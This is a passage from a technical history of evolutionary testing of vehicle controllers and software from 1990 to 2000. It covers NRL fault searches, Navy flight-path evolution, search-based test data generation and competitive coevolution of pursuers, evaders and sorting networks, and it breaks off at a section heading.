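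The five-fault scenario has the highest score at w = 0.5, the one-fault scenario has the highest at w = 1, and the two tie at w = 0.75. Each additional fault carries a penalty of w/10, so it raises the score only if it increases the loss by more than w/10. The four extra faults in the five-fault scenario increase the loss by 0.3 and carry a total penalty of 0.4 × w.

Both columns describe the same aircraft and controller, but they could give a tester opposite impressions of them. At w = 0.5 the top scenario has five faults, so the controller might seem fairly tough. At w = 1 the tester learns that a single fault causes two-thirds as much damage.

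A high weight can also make fault combinations harder to find. Suppose the altimeter fault and the slow elevator each cause a slightly hard landing, with a loss of 0.05, and together cause a crash, with a loss of 1. At w = 1, a scenario with no faults scores 1.00, either fault alone scores 0.95, and the pair scores 1.80. Because either fault alone scores lower than no fault, selection tends to remove the single-fault scenarios before crossover can combine them. At w = 0.25, the scores are 0.25, 0.275 and 1.20, so each added fault raises the score.

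A tester can avoid the weight by scoring in two stages. Below some limit, say 0.5, the fitness is the loss. Once the loss reaches the limit, the fitness becomes 1 + (1 − number of faults / 10), so the one-fault scenario in the table scores 1.9 and the five-fault scenario scores 1.5. This steers the search first toward scenarios with a high loss, and then toward those that reach the limit with fewer faults. But now the limit is arbitrary. A single fault with a loss of 0.49 scores less than ten faults with a loss of 0.5, although most designers would want to hear about the single fault first.

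Counting faults is also crude, because a compass that is half a degree out and a stopped engine each count as one. Adding up severities is better, but someone still has to decide how severe a stopped engine is compared with a bad compass.

Whatever the formula, a genetic algorithm doesn't guarantee a minimal set of faults. Faults that do nothing often survive because crossover copies them along with the ones that matter. To check a five-fault scenario, the tester needs only five more simulations, each leaving out a different fault. If the aircraft still crashes without the noisy airspeed sensor, that fault was irrelevant, and the tester can drop it and repeat the check on the other four.

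After the designer has repaired the weakness, the old population may be a poor place to start looking for the next one, because it probably consists of close relatives of the failure that no longer happens. Grefenstette addressed a general version of this problem in *Genetic Algorithms for Changing Environments*, another 1992 paper (abstract in Wiley). Genetic algorithms tend to converge quickly, so they are slow to find better solutions that appear in neglected parts of the search space. Grefenstette modified the algorithm to keep its population diverse, and the new version showed "some promise" in an experiment. The testing abstracts don't indicate that the team used it in the fault search.

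### The most faults the vehicle can tolerate

Schultz and colleagues also ran the opposite search, for a maximal set of faults that the vehicle could tolerate without a significant loss of performance. Adding any other fault to such a set would make the vehicle perform unacceptably.

This helps a designer decide where a backup is unnecessary. It can also help an operator decide whether to launch a vehicle with known defects or call off a mission after something breaks. Airlines keep lists of equipment that may be out of order at take-off for much the same purpose. A surprisingly large set can also be informative. If the aircraft lands perfectly without its position fix, the controller may handle the loss well, or it may never have used the position fix.

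A formula for this search could add the share of faults present to the performance that remains:

fitness = number of faults / 10 + v × (1 − performance loss)

The weight v again determines which scenario scores higher. At v = 0.5, a scenario with nine faults and a loss of 0.3 scores 1.25, while one with seven faults and a loss of 0.05 scores 1.175. At v = 1, the seven-fault scenario scores higher, 1.65 to 1.60. The vehicle's owner should decide, preferably before the search starts, whether a loss of 0.3 is tolerable.

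This search can easily produce a large but uninformative set of faults. If a fault triggers only above 500 metres and the landing starts at 300, it never occurs but still adds to the count. A fault that begins after touchdown, or one in a backup sensor that the controller isn't using, also adds to the count. These faults raise the score without affecting the landing, so the genetic algorithm will accumulate them. The tester therefore has to count only the faults that had an effect during the run.

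Starting conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose the aircraft can tolerate seven simultaneous faults from only one start in ten, perhaps when the air is completely calm. If the search tries this set of faults from 30 random starts, there is a 96% chance that at least one run will go well. That run gets a high score, and selection preserves it. A tester who looks only at the best scenario will conclude that the aircraft can cope with seven faults, when it usually can't.

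This problem affects the search for harmful faults less, because a single crash is already a finding. Before anyone relies on a tolerated set of faults, a tester should rerun it from many new starting conditions chosen independently of the search.

The number of times a test must be repeated depends on how large a drop in performance counts as significant. The minefield controller reached its goal in 96% of minefields. Suppose a set of sonar faults lowers this to 86%. In 20 episodes the tester would expect about 19 successes without the faults and 17 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 200 episodes the tester would expect 192 and 172, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

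A vehicle that tolerates a large set of faults may not tolerate every smaller set within it, because faults can cancel each other out. The high-reading altimeter makes the controller raise the nose too late. If another sensor exaggerates how fast the aircraft is sinking, the controller may raise the nose too early. The aircraft might then land hard with either fault alone but smoothly with both. Seven faults can form 126 smaller combinations of at least one fault, and a safe landing with all seven doesn't show that the aircraft would land safely with any of those combinations.

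### How the two searches fit together

If faults never cancel out, a complete list of the minimal harmful sets determines the maximal tolerated sets, and vice versa. For example, suppose there are five faults, A to E, and the minimal harmful sets are {A} and {B, C}. A tolerated set then can't contain A, and it can't contain both B and C, so the maximal tolerated sets are {B, D, E} and {C, D, E}.

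Five faults allow 32 combinations, including the case with no faults. The vehicle fails in the 20 that contain A, or B and C together. The other 12 each lie within one of the two tolerated sets, so the vehicle tolerates them. The two failing sets and two tolerated sets are therefore enough to predict all 32 cases. Running both searches is useful because neither is enough to confirm that it has found everything.

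An incomplete set of results is much less useful. If the tester knows only that B and C together are harmful, and that B, D and E together are tolerable, the tester can classify 16 of the 32 combinations. The other 16 include A alone, the controller's most serious weakness.

In the 1993 abstract, Schultz and colleagues refer to "a minimal set" and "a maximal set", so they may have been satisfied with one good example of each. A complete list of minimal harmful sets could have as many as 252 entries for 10 possible faults and 184,756 for 20, though a real vehicle would probably have far fewer. To find more than one set, the tester would have to run the genetic algorithm repeatedly from different random populations, or use fitness sharing.

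### How strong the evidence is

The team called their 1992 evidence preliminary. According to the abstract in Wiley, they concluded that it suggested the method was "an effective alternative to manual testing" of sophisticated controllers. The 1993 abstract reports only that the team had applied the method to the two searches. It does not compare the method with manual testing, identify the faults in the sets they found, or give their number.

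The team could have checked the claim about manual testing by giving test engineers and the genetic algorithm the same controller and the same amount of simulator time, then counting the distinct failures each found. Neither abstract mentions such an experiment or a comparison with random sampling, so it is hard to know how much the algorithm helped. For example, if one random scenario in a hundred makes the vehicle fail, 10,000 random runs will find about a hundred failures.

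An even simpler way to look for the smallest harmful sets is to run each fault alone, then every pair, and stop at the first failure. With ten yes-or-no faults, this takes at most 55 runs, and if one fails, the tester knows that no smaller set would have caused a failure. With the 20 faults and 5 severities of the landing example, it takes up to 4,850 runs, or a little over three days. A genetic algorithm becomes worthwhile when the harmful sets are larger than pairs, or when triggers, starting times and weather multiply the number of cases. The 1992 search may well have met one of these conditions, but the abstracts don't give enough information to tell, since they omit the number of faults and how the team coded them.

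It would also have been useful to ask the controller's designers whether the scenarios were physically possible, whether they already knew about the weaknesses, and whether they changed the controller as a result. Finding one failure that surprised them would be more useful than finding 50 they already expected. The abstracts do not mention the designers' views.

The 1992 abstract also describes only one controller, which used subsumption. This was probably a favourable choice for a first demonstration, because engineers find it hard to foresee how subsumption layers will interact, and a search over combinations ought to be good at finding the resulting failures. A planning controller might fail in other ways, such as taking too long to produce a new plan after a fault. Testing for that would need a score that measures delay as well as damage. The method allows for such a score, but one example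 can't show that it works equally well across different designs.

The abstracts show only that by 1993 the team had connected a genetic algorithm to a vehicle simulator and used it to choose combinations of faults automatically and to look for both fragile and robust behaviour. This was unusual enough that Davies and colleagues, the Navy flight testers, could write in 1994 that nobody had yet used genetic algorithms for testing, even though they listed the 1992 paper in their references.

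## Trials by Navy flight testers and software engineers, 1992 to 1998

Davies, McMaster and Stark worked at the Navy's aircraft test centre at Patuxent River, Maryland. The military was paying for programs that would advise a fighter pilot in combat, and the three testers knew of no rigorous way to find out when the advice would be bad. Genetic algorithms had already evolved ways for a simulated plane to evade missiles. In their 1994 paper, the testers proposed running a genetic algorithm "in reverse" to search for the situations in which the software did worst. The Office of Naval Technology paid for part of the work.

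### The Pilot's Associate

Their main example was the Pilot's Associate, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force had been developing since the mid-1980s. It consisted of five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Banks and Lizza (1991) explain in *Pilot's Associate* that one system assessed the situation outside the aircraft and another monitored the aircraft's own systems. Two more planned the response to threats and the rest of the mission, and the fifth handled communication with the pilot.

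Good Science Project's history of three DARPA computing projects, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, describes a demonstration by Lockheed in March 1988. In a simulated cockpit, the software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took three hours to work through half an hour of flight. The five systems each had their own objective and sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice, so Lockheed had to add a model of the pilot's plans and goals to make the advice consistent.

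Banks and Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager for the project, wrote that methods for checking such systems were lacking and that this was "quickly becoming a program issue". Lockheed's team tested the software extensively. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) lists simulated air combat, tests of individual pieces of software, and trials with pilots. Someone has to choose the combat situations for tests like these, and the Navy testers hoped to automate that choice.

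An adviser is harder to test this way than a controller. A controller flies the simulated aircraft, so a computer can run thousands of scenarios unattended. The Pilot's Associate only made suggestions, and the outcome of a fight depended on how the pilot used them, so an automatic search would also have needed a simulated pilot. At the 1988 speed, even a modest search of 20 generations, each with 20 half-hour scenarios, would have taken 50 days.

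Davies and colleagues did not run any part of the Pilot's Associate in their experiments. By the time they published, the project had probably missed its chance to be used in a cockpit. Good Science Project says this happened in about 1991, partly because the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would put the aircraft. A search over enemy flight paths might have been a good way to identify those manoeuvres.

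### Evolving an enemy's flight path

The testers first tried their algorithm on an abstract geometry problem unrelated to flying. It found the best answer after examining less than 2% of the possibilities, whereas a random search for a single best answer would examine about half of them on average.

They then used the algorithm to evolve the path of a hostile interceptor attacking a friendly fighter escort. Each test case was a path divided into legs, which the program stored as values of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw at a series of moments. If each leg had one value for each of the four, a five-leg path was a list of 20 numbers and a ten-leg path was a list of 40. Even with ten possible settings for each number, doubling the legs would increase the number of possible paths from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰.

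A formula scored each path, and in this study a low score was good for the interceptor. The first version measured only distance. Scores improved quickly, but the formula didn't penalize negative altitudes, so some of the resulting paths took the interceptor underground.

For the second version, the testers took realistic limits on values such as speed from a Jane's manual, a standard reference on military aircraft. They also began to reward a low angle-off on the last leg, meaning that the interceptor ends up pointing in nearly the same direction as its target. The new paths were more interesting, but the testers still thought them simplistic.

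Next they varied how new paths entered the population. In one method, the children replaced the whole population in every generation. In the others, the algorithm made only two children at a time, and these replaced either the two worst paths or two paths chosen at random. The testers could also have the program reject a child that duplicated an existing path. They began with five legs and a population of 20, then increased the legs to ten, and finally raised the population to 100.

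| Paths replaced | Five legs, population 20 | Ten legs, populations of 20 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The two worst | Good scores from the start, rapid convergence | Very poor scores, then a drop to middling ones |
| Two at random | Poor scores; in one run, a sharp improvement near the end | Very poor scores, then a change in the paths at some point |
| All of them | Not discussed | Middling scores that jumped around; almost twice the running time |

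Discarding the worst paths clearly worked best on the small problem, but with ten legs that early advantage disappeared, even in the larger population. The paper does not report averages over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance, since a genetic algorithm can do well or badly on the same problem depending on its random starting population.

For offline runs that generate test cases, the testers recommended a large population with either full or random replacement, because these settings keep more variety. For good online performance, they preferred a small population that discards its worst members and excludes duplicates, because it changes faster.

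### Missing the lethal cone

The most informative experiment used a third formula. It combined the distance to a calculated intercept point, a low angle-off in the last moments, and the interceptor's position in the target's "lethal cone", a 60-degree region from which an attack is especially dangerous. Position in the cone counted only once the interceptor was within two miles.

This search got stuck at a local optimum and missed the cone. The testers concluded that the difficulty was getting the interceptor close to the aircraft at all. The algorithm was evolving raw control settings, and most random combinations of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw take an aircraft nowhere useful, so it had not got as far as learning the best way to attack. For an interceptor that was already close, the cone was not an especially small target. If 60 degrees was its full width, it covered about 7% of the directions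 around the aircraft, or roughly one random position in 15.

They could tell that the search had failed only because they had written the formula and knew where its best score was. A tester of real software would not have known that.

The formula also represented a case that ought to be easy. The testers expected a system's performance to vary in three ways. It could change smoothly, as the chance of a kill does with the attacker's position in the cone. It could drop abruptly, for example when a target flies at one of the "blind speeds" at which a pulse-Doppler radar can't tell it from the ground. Or it could have smaller, gentler dips. Their experiments began with smooth change, which gives a search the most guidance, so they could not yet say how the method would cope with a sudden drop.

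Davies and colleagues believed that a longer run would have found the cone, though inefficiently. They could not easily check, because their Macintosh II desktop computer was too slow for extended runs. NRL, by contrast, had spread its missile-evasion experiments over 128 processors. At the time of writing, the Navy testers were moving their program to a faster Silicon Graphics workstation. More speed would have helped, but even a fast computer can waste time on a population that has settled in the wrong place. Most of the changes the testers proposed were to how they had set up the problem.

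### What the testers would have changed

Their first proposal was to keep impossible cases out of the population. In the experiments, the program spent time evaluating paths that went underground before giving them bad scores. The proposed change would have the program reject such paths before scoring them, much as JPL's planning program later did for Dawn.

The testers wanted to exclude any case that "would not or could not" occur in operation. Excluding negative altitudes is sensible because an aircraft could not fly underground. But saying that an enemy would not attack from some awkward direction is only an opinion about the enemy. If the testers build that opinion into the search, it will never find an attack that proves them wrong, and it will have the same blind spot as hand-picked tests.

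They also proposed fixing the parts of a test that don't need to vary. The interceptor has to approach its target in every worthwhile case, so the program could supply the approach and evolve only the attack. In a ten-leg path with the first seven legs fixed, the search would have 12 numbers to choose instead of 40. Alternatively, the search could combine larger manoeuvres, such as "close to two miles" or "turn in behind the target", and leave the thrust and roll to another program. Either change would address the failure they had just seen. But the search could then no longer find an unusual approach, so the tester would have to be fairly sure that the interesting behaviour comes later.

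Their last proposal was to save a snapshot of the population whenever its scores changed by more than a set amount. A genetic algorithm may find a minor weakness in generation 30 and abandon it by generation 60 for a more serious one. An engineer would want to repair both, but without a record the minor one is lost. Snapshots preserve only the small weaknesses that the search happens to find and do not direct it towards others. Saving everything might have been simpler, since a run of 100 generations with 100 ten-leg paths in each comes to 400,000 numbers, little more than a floppy disk held at the time.

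The paper recommends these changes without testing them. It also doesn't compare the algorithm with random flight paths or with attacks designed by an experienced pilot, so it can't show that the algorithm was better than either, even where it worked.

### Evolving inputs for ordinary programs

In the same years, software engineers were using genetic algorithms on a more manageable problem, that of finding inputs that would make a program run every part of its code, since a test can't reveal a bug in a line that never runs. Myra Cohen, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, traces the idea of searching for such inputs to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976. Bogdan Korel revived it around 1990 with a method that started from one input and improved it step by step.

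A common test problem was a small program that takes three side lengths and reports whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles, scalene or impossible. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, describes it as a benchmark used in many papers. If the lengths are random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, only one input in a million has three equal sides, so random testing will rarely reach the code for equilateral triangles.

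A genetic algorithm can reach a part of the code that no test has reached because the engineers add instructions to the program that record how close each input came. Where the program checks whether side a equals side b, the score can depend on the difference between them. Sides of 400 and 410 differ by 10 and sides of 400 and 900 differ by 500, so the algorithm favours the first pair, though neither pair is equal. It then repeats the process for the next unreached part of the code.

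Small details of the coding matter here too. Many early genetic algorithms stored numbers in binary, where 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. Moving from 7 to 8 means changing all four digits at once, which mutation will rarely do. In Gray code, another notation, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so the same move changes only one digit.

In *The Automatic Generation of Software Test Data Using Genetic Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glamorgan in Wales, Sthamer (1995) used Gray code and scores of this type to test several small programs, including a triangle classifier, a quadratic equation solver and a commercial sorting routine. The genetic algorithm reached every branch and needed up to a hundred times fewer tests than random testing. In *The Automatic Generation Of Software Test Data Sets Using Adaptive Search Techniques*, Jones, Sthamer and colleagues (1995) also derived tests from a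 formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do.

Sthamer found that genetic algorithms had the greatest advantage over random testing where the inputs that reached a branch were rarest. This is consistent with the Navy testers' warning about needle-in-the-haystack problems. Equal sides are rare, but a genetic algorithm can work toward them because the difference between the sides shrinks steadily as the search gets closer.

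### A comparison with random testing

In *Genetic Algorithms for Dynamic Test Data Generation* (1997), Michael, McGraw and colleagues gave random testing and a genetic algorithm the same number of program runs and compared their condition-decision coverage, a measure of how much of the code's decision-making the tests exercise. For an instruction that applies if the speed is below 30 and the height is below 15, full coverage requires tests in which each condition is true at least once and false at least once, and in which the program both follows the instruction and skips it.

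| Program | Random testing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle classification | 48.6% | 84.3% |
| Binary search | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Warshall's algorithm (finds connections in a network) | 91.7% | 100% |
| Days between two dates | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| Quadratic formula | 75% | 75% |
| Bubble sort, second version | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Four other small programs | 100% | 100% |
| Controller for a metal press, 210 lines | About 41% | 60% |
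| Part of an autopilot, 2,046 lines | Just over 55% | About 85% |

The genetic algorithm never did worse than random testing, but it only matched it on six of the ten small programs. On four of those, random testing had already reached full coverage. The triangle result is unusual because it accounts for more than half of the total improvement across the ten programs. Average coverage rose only from about 75% to 81%.

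The two larger programs are better evidence for using the method on controllers because both were real control software, and random testing left about half of their conditions uncovered. Michael and colleagues concluded that random testing becomes less useful as programs get more complex. This is plausible, but two programs are a small sample. They called the study preliminary and had not yet compared their algorithm with Korel's simpler search.

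They also listed a weakness in the way their program handled yes-or-no variables. Suppose the code first uses the aircraft's height to work out whether it is "ready to land", and later checks only that answer. The later check gives the search only a yes or no, not whether the height was wrong by one metre or a thousand. They suggested scoring the original comparison, at the point where the program sets the variable.

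These percentages measure code coverage, not failures. An autopilot can run every line of its code and still crash the aircraft, and the 85% does not measure how the aircraft behaved. Sthamer partly addressed this by planting small errors in the programs to see whether the evolved tests would expose them. Coverage was still of practical use in aviation. Michael and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration already required makers of safety-critical aviation software to meet a coverage standard, and that engineers often wrote the necessary tests by hand.

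The software engineers also had an easier job than the flight testers. If a small program finishes in a thousandth of a second, 100,000 tests take less than two minutes, while the same number of one-minute simulated landings takes 69 days. The engineers could see inside the program and score each decision separately. Three random numbers are also always a valid input, even if they don't make a triangle, whereas a random list of control settings may describe a flight that no aircraft could make.

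Tracey, Clark and Mander (1998), at the University of York, used simulated annealing instead of a genetic algorithm in *Automated Program Flaw Finding using Simulated Annealing*. This method keeps a single candidate and repeatedly tries a small change to it. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which allows it to leave a local optimum. In the version McMinn gives, the probability of accepting a worse candidate is e^(−δ/t), where δ is how much worse it is and t is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The search therefore becomes less likely to accept a given change for the worse as it proceeds. A change that is worse by 10 has a 37% chance of acceptance when t is 10, but less than 1% when t is 2.

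The flight testers and the software engineers seem to have had little contact. Girgis (2005) gives nine examples of studies from 1994 to 2001 that used genetic algorithms to generate test data, but includes neither the NRL work nor the Patuxent River paper. Michael and colleagues cite neither. The software engineers' method of working through a program one condition at a time might have helped the Navy testers with the lethal cone. The testers could have treated "within two miles" as one target and "inside the cone" as the next, saved the interceptor paths that reached the first, and started the search for the second from those.

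## Pursuers and evaders evolved against each other, 1990 to 2000

The Navy testers evolved an interceptor, but the fighter it attacked never learned to defend itself. Only one side adapted in NRL's work too. In the missile experiments of Grefenstette and colleagues, the plane learned while the missile followed fixed rules, and the fault search tested a fixed controller. Other researchers in the 1990s evolved both sides at once, a method called competitive coevolution. It typically uses two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, and scores each member by how well it does against members of the other population.

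### Two populations in one loop

Suppose the search starts with 50 random pursuers and 50 random evaders, and the simulator runs chases between them. Matching every pursuer with every evader takes 2,500 chases per generation, so many programs give each individual only a few opponents.

Each chase counts toward the scores of both sides. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* gives the usual rule for evolving solutions alongside test cases. A solution's fitness is proportional to the number of test cases it solves, and a test case's fitness is proportional to the number of solutions that fail it. If the evaders are the solutions and the pursuers are the test cases, an evader that escapes from 30 of the 50 pursuers scores 30, and a pursuer that catches 45 of the 50 evaders scores 45.

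Selection, crossover and mutation then work as they did in the landing example, but separately in each population, so pursuers have only pursuers as parents. The two new generations are tested against each other in the simulator, and the loop repeats.

A pursuer that catches 45 evaders in one generation may catch only 10 a few generations later, even if it hasn't changed, because most of the evaders it then faces are descendants of those that escaped. Its score applies only to the set of chases it came from.

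The fault search doesn't have this problem. A fault scenario that crashes the aircraft once will crash it again if the controller is unchanged and the simulator has no randomness. In coevolution the system under test changes every generation, so a test case that exposes a weakness now may be useless later. But the second population also repairs the weaknesses, whereas NRL's fault search could only show them to designers, and someone still had to fix them.

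### Sorting networks and their parasites

The best-known early experiment, described in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), evolved sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed sequence of steps called exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers in two particular positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Shorter networks are better because every exchange takes time or hardware.

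A network can sort three numbers with three exchanges, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. To check a network that lacks the last exchange, a tester needs only sequences of zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of those correctly will sort anything. The shortened network sorts seven of the eight such sequences of length three and fails only on 1, 1, 0, which comes out as 1, 0, 1. A tester who omits that sequence will miss the fault.

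Hillis worked on sorting networks for 16 numbers. Bose and Nelson conjectured in 1962 that their network of 65 exchanges was the shortest possible for this task, but within seven years others had reduced the number to 60.

In the first version of the experiment, only the networks evolved. Hillis scored each one on a random sample of test cases, kept the better half of the population, and bred the next generation from that half. The population had 65,536 networks, laid out on a grid so that each mated with a near neighbour. Runs lasted up to 5,000 generations on a computer with as many processors as networks.

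Progress usually stopped early. One good network, or a few equally good ones, spread until their relatives filled the grid. Where two kinds met, their offspring didn't work, so crossover couldn't combine them into something better. After the first few generations, nearly every network also passed nearly every test, so most of the testing no longer helped selection distinguish better networks from worse ones.

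Hillis then let the test cases evolve too, in groups of 10 to 20 that he called parasites. Each parasite shared a grid location with one network, and its score was the number of its tests that the network failed. If a flawed network spread across the grid, test cases that exposed its flaw could spread after it and remove its advantage. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck within a few hundred generations, while runs with them showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

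| Network for 16 numbers | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and separately Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Evolved with random test cases | 65 |
| Evolved with parasites | 61 |

Coevolution produced a network with four fewer exchanges, within one of the best human design. Each generation also took less computation, because 20 well-chosen tests out of a possible 65,536 were enough to separate good networks from bad.

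The result is a little less impressive than it looks. Most of the known short networks begin with the same 32 exchanges, and Hillis put those into every starting network, so evolution mainly had to find the second half. Hillis also reports only the best network from each method. The paper describes the runs with parasites as "consistently better and faster", but it doesn't give the number of runs or their average results, so it's hard to tell how much of the four-exchange difference was luck.

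Sorting networks are easier to check than vehicle controllers. However strange the tests that shaped a network, anyone can count its exchanges and find out whether it works by running all 65,536 sequences through it. The researchers who moved on to chases had no such final check, because an evader can't be tested against every possible pursuer, and most of their difficulties follow from this.

### Tag

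In the children's game of tag, the player who is "it" chases another, and the two switch roles after a touch. Reynolds (1994), in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, evolved control programs for simulated vehicles that played tag. Each program had one part for chasing and another for fleeing. Both players face the same task, so Reynolds needed only one population. A program's fitness depended entirely on its games against several others picked at random from that population.

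Reynolds wanted to avoid needing an expert opponent. Random programs would all lose to an expert, and the search would have no way to rank them. When two random programs play each other, both play badly, but one may be slightly better and win. Its descendants then become the opponents for the next players, so the opposition can improve as the players do. Reynolds reports that better strategies did emerge over time.

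The breeding scheme was a compromise between two methods the Navy testers tried in the same year. To make room for new programs, the algorithm removed an existing program at random half the time and one that played poorly the other half.

### Chases between simulated animals

Geoffrey Miller and Dave Cliff at the University of Sussex were interested in chases as a problem in both biology and engineering. In *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* (1994), they argued that a chase requires continuous control of sensing and movement, and that chases have produced some of the most common and most challenging arms races in nature. They also thought such work could be applied to military problems.

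They took a particular interest in unpredictable evasion. A pursuer that can predict where the evader will turn can cut the corner, so the evader may do better to turn at random. Random turns make an evader harder to score, because it may escape a pursuer in one run and be easily caught in the next. Judging how good it is therefore takes many chases.

Even a simple chase allows plenty of strategy. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) includes a version in which the pursuer moves 0.01 units per step and has a minimum turning radius of 0.1 units. The evader moves 0.006 units per step but can change direction instantly. The pursuer always wins on a long straight run, but it needs about 31 steps to turn around, during which the evader can cover 0.19 units, almost the full width of the pursuer's turning circle. A good evader therefore lets the pursuer come close before stepping aside, and a good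 pursuer has to allow for this.

Cliff and Miller published their simulation results in 1995 and 1996. The pursuers and evaders were simulated creatures controlled by neural networks, and their eyes evolved along with the networks. Although nobody had specified where the eyes should point, the pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front, while the evaders usually had eyes that pointed sideways or backwards, as many grazing animals do.

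Good pursuers and good evaders both emerged from random beginnings, but they had adapted rather narrowly to their opponents at the time. The best evader from the final generation would have been good at escaping that generation's pursuers, but it might not have done as well against others.

### Robots and fighter aircraft

NRL also studied coevolution. In 1996, Grefenstette and Daley compared several forms of it for robots in a simulated environment with more than one learner. Secretan and Schiavone (2004) explain in *Genetic Algorithm and Neural Network Hybrids for Controlling Mobile Robots* that the later versions of SAMUEL had built-in support for coevolution. The laboratory now had all the parts it needed to extend its testing work by evolving faults against a controller that evolved to survive them, but its published fault searches kept the controller fixed.

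Robert Smith, Bruce Dike and colleagues applied the idea to air combat. They used a learning classifier system, a program that evolves if-then rules, to discover manoeuvres in a simulated dogfight. In their earlier experiments, only the X-31 learned, and its opponent, an F-16, used fixed tactics. The X-31 was an experimental jet that could manoeuvre at angles where an ordinary fighter would stall. The scoring rewarded keeping the aircraft's nose pointed at its opponent while staying out of the opponent's aim.

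In the work the team published in 2000, two similar aircraft both learned. The team wanted new manoeuvres, not necessarily the best possible ones. That is a sensible aim for coevolution, because an experienced pilot can look at a strange manoeuvre and judge whether it's worth trying, whatever its score. Judging whether the simulated pilots had improved was much harder. When both sides are changing, a higher score may mean that one pilot got better or that the other got worse. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

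Steady scores are just as ambiguous. If the two pilots each win half their fights in both generation 10 and generation 500, they may both have improved greatly or not at all.

### Going round in circles

Sometimes the two sides take turns winning, but neither improves. Suppose Blue and Red can each use tactics A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If both use the same tactic, they draw. Red begins with A, and the two sides then adapt to each other in turn.

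| Step | Change | Outcome | New tactic's score against A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue adopts C | Blue beats A | 50% |
| 2 | Red adopts B | Red beats C | 50% |
| 3 | Blue adopts A | Blue beats B | 50% |
| 4 | Red adopts C | Red beats A | 50% |
| 5 | Blue adopts B | Blue beats C | 50% |
| 6 | Red adopts A | Red beats B | 50% |

Blue's best reply is now C, the tactic it started with. At every step, the side that adapts goes from losing every contest to winning every contest, and over the full circuit each side wins half. Neither side improves overall, since each new tactic has the same combined score against all three, counting a draw as half a win (last column). Someone who saw only the outcomes would conclude that both sides were learning fast.

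A real population has thousands of slightly different strategies and may take dozens of generations to shift from one prevailing strategy to another, so a cycle is much harder to notice. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) treats cycling as the normal result of competitive coevolution. The populations keep rediscovering old solutions that work against whatever their opponents have just switched to.

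An evader may need many coordinated changes to cope with every kind of pursuer, but it may need only one or two mutations to return to a trick that worked 40 generations ago, and that trick helps the evader immediately. Selection favors whatever escapes the current pursuers, so evaders usually return to old tricks instead of evolving a general defense.

The cycle also depends on Blue forgetting old answers. If Blue could keep its answer to B while learning one to C, Red would gain nothing by going back to B. But once Red has stopped using B, a Blue player that has lost its answer to B scores as well as one that still has it. If mutation destroys the answer in 2% of offspring per generation and nothing selects against the loss, only about 13% of the population will still have it after 100 generations. SAMUEL could similarly lose its response to a rare arrangement of mines. In coevolution,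 though, selection favors opponents that bring the old situation back, because it works again.

### When one side wins everything

A different failure occurs when one population gets too far ahead. If the pursuers catch every evader, all the evaders score zero, including any that nearly got away, and all the pursuers have the same perfect score. Selection then becomes random in both populations. Researchers call this loss of gradient, or disengagement.

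Disengagement is more likely when the two jobs differ in difficulty. In tag both players have the same job, but finding an input that a half-built sorting network gets wrong is far easier than building a network that sorts every input correctly. The test cases can therefore easily become too hard for the networks. The same would probably apply to faults. A simulator that allows enough broken parts will always contain a scenario that no controller could survive, and controllers can't learn anything from a population of such scenarios.

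The winning side may also get worse. While every pursuer catches every evader, a mutation that makes a pursuer slightly worse doesn't lower its fitness. The pursuers may therefore decline until a few evaders start to escape. Selection then favors better pursuers again, and they pull ahead.

Partial credit for surviving longer helps, as it did with SAMUEL's plane. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, robot predators similarly had to catch their prey as quickly as possible, and the prey had to avoid capture for as long as possible. Two evaders scored this way tie only if the pursuers catch them equally fast.

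The same kind of problem can appear at the start of evolution. In a game where the players have to find and reach a goal, random controllers may never get there, and if every game is a draw, there are no winners to breed from. Nelson ran into this in 2003 with robots that played Capture the Flag in a maze (*Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*). The fitness function therefore gave credit for simpler abilities while the robots couldn't finish a game, and counted only wins and losses once they could. The credit for simpler abilities relied on a human opinion about what leads to winning, so Nelson designed it to drop out automatically as the population improved.

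*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses disengagement by making the parasites (the test cases) milder. A virus that kills its host at once has trouble spreading, and the paper applies the same idea to tests. Its fitness function favours a test that defeats many solutions but not all, rather than the one that defeats the most.

One formula that does this is:

fitness = 2x/v − (x/v)²

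Here x is a pursuer's number of catches as a share of the best pursuer's, and v is the share that the designer wants to reward most. At v = 0.75, the best pursuer has a fitness of 0.89, one with three-quarters as many catches has a fitness of 1, and one with half as many has a fitness of 0.89. The strongest pursuers no longer take over, so the evaders keep meeting some opponents they can beat. But the formula has to be applied before the gap gets too wide. If every pursuer catches every evader, x is 1 for all of them and they all score the same again.

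The paper tested milder parasites in a simple model and then on sorting networks, and the results suggest that the idea can help in practice. A tester would need to use it carefully, because the formula is designed to select against the most damaging attacks, which are the ones a tester most wants to see. Saving a copy of each of these attacks as it appears would solve the problem.

### Keeping the old opponents

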